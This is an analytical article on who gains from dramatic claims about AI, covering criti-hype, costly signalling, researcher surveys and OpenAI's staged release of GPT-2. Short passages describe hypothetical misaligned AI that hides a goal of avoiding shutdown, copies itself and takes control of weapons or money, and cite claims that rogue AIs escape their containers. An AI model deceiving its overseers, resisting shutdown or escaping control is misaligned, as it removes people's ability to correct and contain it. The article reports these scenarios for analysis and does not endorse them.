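# Commercial Incentives Behind Doom and Hype Claims About Advanced AI

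## Who gains from dramatic claims about AI

Some of the companies that build AI warn that it could end the human race. The same companies, along with the banks and consultancies around them, predict that it will remake the economy. Anyone who makes such a prediction may gain money, attention or influence from it, and so may the people who report on it, campaign on it or argue against it. Critics of the industry often describe the warnings as a kind of advertising. They call them "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and turns them into warnings. The people who give the warnings mostly reply that they are sincere.

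### Doom claims and hype claims

A doom claim is a public claim that advanced AI may cause extinction or another catastrophe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one in October 2026 in the prospectus for its initial public offering. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US companies must list whatever could harm the investment in the prospectus's "risk factors" section, which usually covers competition, regulation and the state of the economy.

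A hype claim is a public claim that overstates what AI can do, will soon do or will earn. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that AI will "fix" the climate crisis. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, objects that AI is making the crisis worse. Emissions fall when people replace power stations, vehicles and furnaces. AI can help design the replacements, but that doesn't get them built, so "fix" overstates what the technology can do alone. Not every bold claim is hype. Anthropic's prospectus refers to AI that can "transform every sector of the global economy" (quoted by Reuters reporters in *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, The Business Times, 2026). That is promotion, but it may come true, and it becomes a hype claim only if someone shows that the company promised too much.

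Many doom claims concern alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system, adjusting it until its output scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may end up with a goal slightly different from the one they wanted. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour retells the resulting worry, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system whose unintended goal was, say, to avoid being switched off would have a reason to hide that goal until it could act on it. It might then copy itself to other computers and take control of weapons or money. Seymour himself thinks this story mistakes a regular pattern in a program's output for a goal that can cause things. A bad enough alignment failure would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction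 or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A system that obeys its user perfectly could also cause disaster by helping that user make a biological weapon.

### What each party sells

A dramatic claim can bring the speaker attention, money or favourable rules. Attention means readers, followers and invitations to advise governments. Money means sales, investment, fees, grants and donations. Favourable rules are laws that help the speaker or hinder a rival. A speaker can easily gain one of these while losing another.

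Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell subscriptions and access to their models, so hype claims could obviously help them. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that doom claims help too. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. Customers could infer that such a technology can surely handle routine office work. Seymour adds that danger gives a lab its reason to exist, because its staff can argue that careless people will build the technology if careful people do not. A lab that persuades lawmakers of the danger may also get licensing rules that a large company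 can afford to meet and a start-up cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules are shaped to serve the regulated firms rather than the public.

Warnings about AI can also do considerable harm to the lab that makes them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A lab could therefore lose more than it gains from a doom claim, and the claim alone doesn't show whether the lab comes out ahead.

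Investors gain when the price of their holdings rises, even if they make no claims themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its first sale of shares to the US public, states on its cover that existing shareholders will sell some of their own shares alongside the new ones and keep the proceeds. The banks that arrange the sale, including Goldman Sachs, take their fee out of the price of the shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic in late November as a $1 trillion public company. At that value, a 1% holding is worth about $10 billion and gains $1 billion whenever the price rises by 10%. An investor who has bet on a fall in the price gains from claims that lower it. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), hype always benefits some actors and harms others.

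Consultancies sell advice to managers who do not know what to do about a new technology. They use free forecasts to attract clients, and the bigger the change a forecast predicts, the more a client needs help. One consultancy, Gartner, has a product that describes hype. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, describe this Hype Cycle, introduced in 1995, in which a technology passes from an early trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. Consultancies can sell advice at every stage. The firms also have clients among the companies they write about. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* is an example, published by Futurum Group, an advisory firm that discloses that it works for companies it covers.

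News media and individual writers sell attention more or less directly, so it hardly matters to their business which side is right. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo paired an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat of extinction is real, with a sceptical one, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026). The editor's note above Marx's essay explained the pairing and asked readers to become paying subscribers. Some publishers also have a competing interest. Lewis and colleagues name The Wall Street Journal and Axios among the outlets that work with OpenAI, so a newsroom may be reporting on its own business partner. They also observe that journalists can gain standing among colleagues by championing a new technology, and protect that standing by rejecting one.

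Campaign groups depend on donations and judge their success by the laws that get passed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked labs to pause work on more powerful systems because of "profound risks to society and humanity". A group working on those risks matters more if the public believes in them. Pull The Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI's harms, also asks for donations at the top of the page where it published Jones's essay. The essay dismisses extinction warnings as self-promotion that hides everyday damage such as copyright theft. Jones later ran it in his own newsletter with a request for paid subscriptions.

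The last group is the academic and political critics, who sell books, magazines and ideas and compete for posts and grants. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) lists "researchers who have academic departments to fund" among the beneficiaries of hype, along with entrepreneurs with products. Serazio mentions his most recent book in the article that calls doom a sales pitch. The socialist magazine Jacobin ran Seymour's essay beside an offer of four issues for $20. These sums are trivial next to a share sale, but they should be compared with the speaker's own income, and a small sum or a little fame can matter a lot to one writer.

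### Four questions for any claim

A list of who might gain settles very little by itself. Four questions take the matter further, and they apply equally to a lab, a bank and a critic of both:

1. What could the speaker gain?
2. Did the gain arrive?
3. Would the speaker have said it anyway?
4. Is the claim true whatever the motive?

Estimates of the possible gain from a dramatic claim should subtract the possible loss, such as the political backlash that Anthropic includes in its own list of risks. The gain also has to reach the person speaking to count as their incentive. An employee with shares, an employee without them and a professor with a contract from the same company may make the same claim but stand to gain very different amounts.

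Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the 2023 letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused the investment. The models also improved enormously in those years, and customers bought them. Better evidence would come from comparing labs that warned with labs that kept quiet, or from the reasons investors and customers gave for their decisions.

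One way to judge whether people would have made the same claims without a reward is to look at times when the reward was missing or the claim was inconvenient. Seymour, though hostile, does not doubt the good faith of the insiders who issue warnings, and he notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, long before it had a popular product. Its founders did need money, however, so the reward was not entirely absent. Anthropic's prospectus provides another test, because if doom attracts investors, a company should emphasize it most in a document written for them. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. That counts against the idea that doom sells, at least to shareholders. The warnings that remain are not clear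 evidence of sincerity either, because a full list of risks also protects a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, and lawyers would want some warning included whatever the founders believed.

Whether a dramatic claim about AI is true depends on AI and hardly at all on who makes the claim. Hype claims with a date attached are easy to check once the date arrives, but doom claims are harder. Jones complains that the industry has raised alarms for years and that none of them has come to pass. That record would disprove a forecast of certain disaster by 2026, but it is weak evidence against a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the estimate he attributes to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Even if that estimate were exactly right, there would be no extinction in that period nine times out of ten. Other evidence is more useful, such as tests of whether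 models really hide their aims.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* specifies that the origin must be irrelevant to the claim. Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, likewise allows that a claim's history can be informative but holds that it need not decide whether the claim is true. The circumstantial *ad hominem* is a related argument, which charges that someone's position is supported by self-interest rather than evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within the law. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving even though the studies may be sound.

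The most common reply to the labs' warnings is that they would stop building if they believed them. This doesn't show that the warnings are false, just as a neighbour who never exercises can still be right to recommend it. It is fair evidence about the labs' sincerity, although a lab can reply that rivals would carry on without it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, combines two arguments that should be judged separately. The first is that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, which, if he is right, is a good reason to trust the next one less. The second is that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. That may be so, but their jobs also let them see models that outsiders cannot.

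A motive for making a claim matters because it changes how often people would make the claim if it were false. Suppose 100 labs are each about to release a model, and ten have found a serious danger in theirs. All ten say so. Before hearing from a given lab, an outsider who knows only these proportions would put the chance that it has found a serious danger at 10%.

- If 9 of the other 90 labs also warn, falsely, then 19 labs warn and 10 are right. A warning raises the outsider's estimate to about 53%.
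- If warnings bring publicity and 45 of the 90 warn falsely, 10 out of 55 are right, and the estimate is about 18%.
- If the publicity is so good that all 90 warn, the estimate is 10%, exactly where it began.

A strong motive to warn can make a lab's warning worthless as evidence, but the motive alone doesn't justify thinking the danger is less likely than it seemed before the warning. To conclude that, an outsider would need some reason to think that labs warn less often when the danger is real than when it isn't.

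### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call the last case in that list cheap talk, a statement that anyone can make without loss, whether or not they believe it. Its opposite is a costly signal, a statement or act that would bring a heavy loss to a speaker who did not believe it.

Suppose that ten of 100 labs have found a real danger in their models, and that the publicity from a warning is worth $30 million to any lab. If warnings cost nothing, all 100 labs warn, and an outsider can't tell which ones found a danger. Now suppose that a lab can also hold its model back for six months, which costs $100 million in lost sales. A lab that found no danger would end up $70 million worse off by waiting, so it releases the model. A lab that found a danger expects a release to cause an accident costing it $200 million, so waiting leaves it $130 million better off than releasing. Only the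 ten labs with a real finding wait, and the outsider can now tell which they are.

The separation depends on how much the publicity is worth. If holding a model back brought $120 million worth of headlines, a lab with nothing to hide would make $20 million by pretending, so all 100 would wait and the outsider's estimate would return to 10%. An act that looks like a sacrifice can therefore give outsiders no information, and calling it a costly signal requires estimating both the cost and the reward. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes a similar check called "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

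CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if they back down. That definition suits promises better than warnings, but CSET's four mechanisms are useful for both. A lab can tie its hands by committing publicly to test its models, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It can sink costs up front, for example by spending on testing facilities. It can accept instalment costs, such as years of outside checks. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays now and may recover later, such as research into models whose workings people can inspect.

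In 2026 Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for "any lawful purpose", a phrase that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. The refusal was expensive, so it is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep those particular limits. It is much weaker evidence that the company believes AI could cause extinction, and no evidence that this belief is correct.

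## The criti-hype argument and its critics

Lee Vinsel defined "criti-hype" as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". His essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, published in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, criticized writers who attacked technologies such as self-driving cars and blockchain without checking whether the technology worked. Vinsel likened these critics to people who take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes" (the passage also appears in the blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*).

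Criticism relies on hype when the critic accepts the promoter's account of what a technology can do. It also spreads the hype, because readers then hear the same claims from someone with no apparent reason to flatter the company. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the phrase "mind-control ray" to mock Mark Zuckerberg's repeated, exaggerated claims to investors that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook can control its users' minds helps Zuckerberg make that pitch. Vinsel's own examples include Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, about companies that use personal data to predict and steer behaviour, and *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which former technology workers describe social media as manipulative.

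Vinsel was harshest about academics. He wrote that since at least the 1990s, university researchers have won large grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another, and that many, though not all, repeated or even inflated the industry's predictions and then discussed the "risks". Researchers do have a motive to exaggerate, since a grant to study the dangers of a technology is hard to renew if the technology turns out to be dull. But to show that the money shaped their conclusions, Vinsel would need to compare them with researchers who had no such grants. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that progressive academics denounce technology's harms in public but choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which isn't yet hurting anybody.

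### How the argument moved to AI

In February 2023, Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay as excellent and explained that criti-hype "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). He also mentioned advocates' hype, but while Vinsel objected mainly that critics exaggerate what a technology can do, LeCun objected mainly that they exaggerate the harm it might cause. Under LeCun's reading, a scientist employed by a technology company could use the word against people who worried about the company's products.

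The companies soon began to warn about their own technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he thought most of the signatories were sincere, but that "doomsaying is great marketing." The title of Vice's podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, blames the companies, although the presenters admitted that their own technology desk was "often fond of" this kind of doom.

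Richard Seymour applied Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to AI labs in a September 2026 essay for Jacobin. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, had publicly backed him up. Seymour asked why a technology company would let a senior employee say such a thing.

Vinsel's promoter and critic are different people. In the AI version, one company builds the product, promotes it and warns about it, so part of his argument no longer applies. Vinsel faulted critics for repeating claims they had not checked, but researchers at a lab can test the model themselves, though they may still be mistaken or dishonest. The account of motive also has to change, because a critic can help a company by accident, while a company that keeps frightening people about its own product presumably has a reason.

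A warning that AI may kill everyone also advertises its power, as Serazio argued, however sincere the speaker is. But it is hype only if the speaker exaggerates that power, which depends on what the technology can do at the time. In 2023 Calo saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could evade every attempt to contain it. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, is just as impatient with science-fiction scenarios, and as a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies he has little reason to flatter them. Yet he finds it plausible that rogue AIs could hack their way out of their containers, and says this is already happening. A warning that Vinsel could fairly have called criti-hype in 2021 may have become accurate by 2026.

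### Three claims in one

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the whole argument. He separates three claims that cynics make about the warnings: that talk of danger sells the product, that it distracts from present harms, and that it wins rules that protect big companies. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim that warnings about AI help sell it depends on customers and investors taking danger as a sign of power. The appeal of that power must also outweigh the fear, since some buyers will avoid a product whose maker calls it dangerous. Calo adds that managers, teachers and governments who hear how powerful AI is will worry about falling behind those who use it. To explain why labs issue warnings, and not just who profits from them, critics must also show that the labs expect to gain. It would count against the claim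 if labs stopped issuing warnings when seeking investment, or if rivals that never mention extinction sold just as well. The models that labs have withheld as too dangerous provide a more direct test.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the distraction claim most fully in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. The article starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to future threats rather than asking for more research. He points out that official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 do not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der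 Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks Elon Musk had already used distraction in 2013, when he promoted his "hyperloop" to stop plans for high-speed rail in California.

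This argument depends on attention being scarce, so that worry about extinction displaces worry about bias or surveillance. Calo says that "money and attention are finite". The argument also depends on the distraction being cheap for companies. Calo expects it would be, because workshops and white papers on extinction cost far less than repairing the damage AI already does to workers and the environment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Experiments can measure whether people who hear about extinction stay just as concerned about present harms, and the claim would fail if they do. Kayser-Bril's dates are suggestive, but they don't show that extinction talk changed von der Leyen's mind. Companies lobby against expensive rules in many other ways, and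 politicians can want weaker rules for the sake of economic growth. A lawmaker who dropped a measure on bias and gave extinction as the reason would be much better evidence.

Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry, which deals with catastrophic risk, always played that risk down. He uses this to show how novel the AI industry's strategy is. But the comparison is a problem for the claim that fear helps sell AI, since the closest comparable industry evidently thought fear was bad for business.

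Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three stories. It requires that labs want strict rules, that those rules cost small rivals more than large companies, and that lawmakers write them because of the warnings. Matthew Petti makes a libertarian version of the argument in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026). He argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent, which could happen even if everyone involved meant well. Labs lobbying against binding rules would be evidence against the stronger version, in which labs seek strict rules, and so would laws that burden only the largest developers. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of powerful models.

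The distraction claim, that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, is hard to reconcile with the rules claim, that they do so to get regulation. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. Kayser-Bril suggests that the companies wanted both to make present risks look small and to be the only people trusted to control future ones. This explanation is consistent, but it requires the companies to steer lawmakers quite precisely. Critics who make both claims should specify which rules the companies wanted and which they hoped to avoid.

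### Worried researchers outside the labs

Alexander's main reply is that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them. His evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2024 round of a survey that Katja Grace leads. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

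Surveys like these can mislead if people who are worried about AI are more likely to respond. After the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the wording of the questions and to funding linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on existential risk. Grace responds to the usual complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Each respondent got two differently worded questions about extinction, and the median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one.

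Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median was also 5%. Only about a tenth of the sample said the topic had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace is less convincing on the funding. She says money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little need to please any one donor, but the donors still chose to fund a survey on this topic rather than another.

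The FAQ also bears on Alexander's comparison, because it reports that Grace checked people in industry and academia separately in 2023 and that both groups gave a median of at least 5%. That supports his view that the fear isn't confined to company staff, though the two groups may not be equally worried. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from labs and universities, held in late summer 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI would improve itself explosively. Twenty-five interviews can't settle how common either opinion is, and people who doubt one route to catastrophe can also worry about others. Still, the evidence doesn't support the phrase "just as concerned".

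Another difficulty is that Vinsel's original targets were academics, and AI professors benefit when people think AI matters. But survey respondents get no publicity for their answers, and AI Impacts paid them for taking part, whatever they answered. Their incentive to exaggerate is therefore weak, which makes the survey better evidence of what researchers believe than public statements are. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates.

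Alexander also points to people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. These sacrifices suggest sincerity, since people are unlikely to give up that much money for a belief they don't hold. Fame may make up for some of the loss, since Coxon's post had 24.1 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned. People who resign over a danger are by definition worried about it, so their departures are weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

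Kokotajlo's case also counts against Seymour, who did not question the employees' sincerity but asked why the company let them speak. If labs profit from frightened insiders, OpenAI should have been glad to see Kokotajlo talk. Coxon goes further in a post printed in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers soften it for the press. People using doom to sell would exaggerate it. Coxon is only one former employee, but he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

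### What Amodei and Altman said earlier

Alexander also argues that the heads of the labs were giving these warnings before they had companies to advertise. He reproduces part of a 62-page strategy discussion from October 2013 among Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned about AI safety. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei had no job in technology. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

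That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that when he proposed a coalition of labs to avert such a race, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Brockman evidently did not see the plan as a way to raise funds, but it involved cooperating with competitors, and he might have felt differently about a frightening speech.

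Amodei's record is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but it can't explain when he says it, to whom, or how loudly. A person can be sincere about a concern and still voice it more often when doing so is good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei published his September 2026 call to slow AI development while Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

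Defenders of the labs also argue from timing. If doom were a sales technique, they say, the warnings should peak when a company is raising money. Yet in October 2024, while Anthropic was trying hard to raise money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how well things could go. Both this point about 2024 and Karpf's about 2026 are fair, but two essays can't establish a pattern. To test for one, someone would have to compare the dates of all of each lab's warnings with the dates of its funding rounds.

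Altman's warnings faded as his company grew. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. If danger sold the product, he would have had reason to keep mentioning it once he had a product to sell. A less flattering reading is that fear of extinction helped a new non-profit attract donors and staff, and Altman dropped the subject when investors and regulators became the more important audience. He may also have changed his mind.

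### Companies that never warned

Most of the largest technology companies have never promoted fear of AI, which weakens the idea that fear is good business. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that worry about an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips most of the industry depends on, has compared the technology to a microwave oven. Some people who make this argument wrongly include Musk's xAI among these companies, even though Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade.

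Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He seems to have judged, years before critics began calling such warnings marketing, that they would hurt his business.

These examples refute the idea that doom claims are profitable for AI companies in general, but they don't show that such claims are unprofitable for Anthropic. Nvidia earns more when everybody builds more, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Meta gave its models away for others to run and modify, and strict licensing would have been a serious obstacle to that. A smaller lab that wants banks and governments to see it as the responsible supplier is in a different position, and its reputation for caution is worth more if competitors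 don't copy it. The silent companies would be better evidence if their size, customers and products were similar to those of the companies that warn.

### Who gains by dismissing the risk

The same test applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. If he owned a tenth of it, his share would be worth $300 million, and a pause on advanced AI could destroy much of that. But his doubts about the danger are older than the company, since he was among the Facebook researchers whom Zuckerberg brought in to argue with Musk in 2014. By the standard Alexander applies to Amodei, this suggests that LeCun is sincere, although Facebook already had an interest in the question, whereas Amodei had no employer in the industry in 2013.

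The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, have a more immediate stake. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) acknowledge that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by present methods will acquire alien goals and kill everyone in pursuit of them. The book relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could only adjust the genome, which contains far less information than a brain, while AI training adjusts every network parameter directly and so allows much finer control. They add that developers have made each generation of models more controllable by releasing them, watching what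 went wrong and fixing it.

Mechanize's business plan does not make these arguments wrong. The one about repeated fixing depends on serious failures appearing while AI is still weak enough for people to correct it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Mechanize's founders expect a long middle stage in which AI systems are roughly as hard to control as a large corporation and people can still correct mistakes. They also complain that the book offers no testable predictions about present systems. One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, in which case their absence today is weak evidence against them. That may be correct, but it makes the warning hard to refute.

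Their incentives show more clearly when their beliefs are taken together. They think AI will be powerful enough to automate the economy and that developers can make it safe as they go along. No other pair of opinions would be as convenient for a company that sells automation, because together they promise a powerful product and give no reason to stop building it. A lab that warns about its own product, by contrast, at least gives regulators an argument for restricting it.

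Critics who prefer to focus on present harms also have a stake in the debate, and Butterick is unusually open about his. He discloses that he is co-counsel for the plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases over AI training, so he has a direct interest in keeping public attention on what the companies have already done.

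## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a finished model can be evidence that a company believes its own warning, provided the company loses more in sales than it gains from the publicity. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at breaking into software, in April 2026. Enough time has passed to check most of OpenAI's warning and part of Anthropic's.

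### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a headline, it could write a matching news story with made-up statistics and quotations from made-up people. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers at the time expected to be able to download and run such models themselves. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would keep the full model private and publish only a much smaller one. Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that no major research group was known to have given safety as its reason for secrecy before.

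OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It conceded that other researchers could build the same thing, but said it wanted to give the field time to discuss the problem first. It called withholding the full model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* makes the worry more concrete. When somebody flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, the comments were recognisable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same format. A program like GPT-2 could write each one differently.

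In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched from withholding GPT-2 to a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions and watching how people used them.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already build something similar |
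| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million and later restated them.)

The press coverage was much more alarming than the announcement. The Guardian told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired described a text generator "too dangerous to make public". Another headline said "Elon Musk's OpenAI" had locked up its creation for the good of humanity, although Musk had left the board a year earlier. In The Independent, the headline of Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) attributed the words "too dangerous" to OpenAI, but they do not appear in the company's announcement.

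OpenAI still had a large part in the coverage. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists had tried the full model before other researchers could. In a post carried by Zeus News, machine-learning professor Zachary Lipton noted that the big stories coincided with the company's blog post, and thought OpenAI had probably arranged this. He also allowed that the fake articles might have genuinely frightened its staff. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Vincent (2019) that the lab had stressed the program's limitations to reporters. He also said it had meant to warn about a broader class of future systems as well as GPT-2, and "should have been more precise on that distinction".

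The other objections were about whether withholding the model did any good. Delip Rao, who had built tools to detect fake news, told Vincent that writing quality rarely holds propagandists back, because they mostly copy and paste from other stories. Spam filters also look at a sender's address and recent activity, so fluent prose isn't enough to get a message through. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed research at Nvidia, said that secrecy put academics at a disadvantage while any determined government could afford to rebuild the model. Academics had something to lose, since they would have used the free download, but her argument about governments holds regardless.

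The effect of withholding GPT-2 depended partly on how much it would cost to rebuild. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding the model in a month would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps double that after some trial and error. He pointed out that this cost would stop a small organisation but not a foreign power trying to swing an election, and that small organisations were the ones who might build defences. He also thought a few months' warning was valuable, but said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

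In August, roughly six months after OpenAI withheld the full-size model, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models rebuilt it and let anyone download their version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large.

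OpenAI used those months to run some useful tests. Cornell researchers showed people GPT-2 articles that a human had selected from the model's output, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later Cornell test, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. OpenAI cited the small gain from the half-size to the full model as a reason to publish the full one. That is reasonable once the smaller version is public, but a lab that compares each model only with the previous one could keep releasing stronger models without ever finding a reason to stop, even if the total increase was large.

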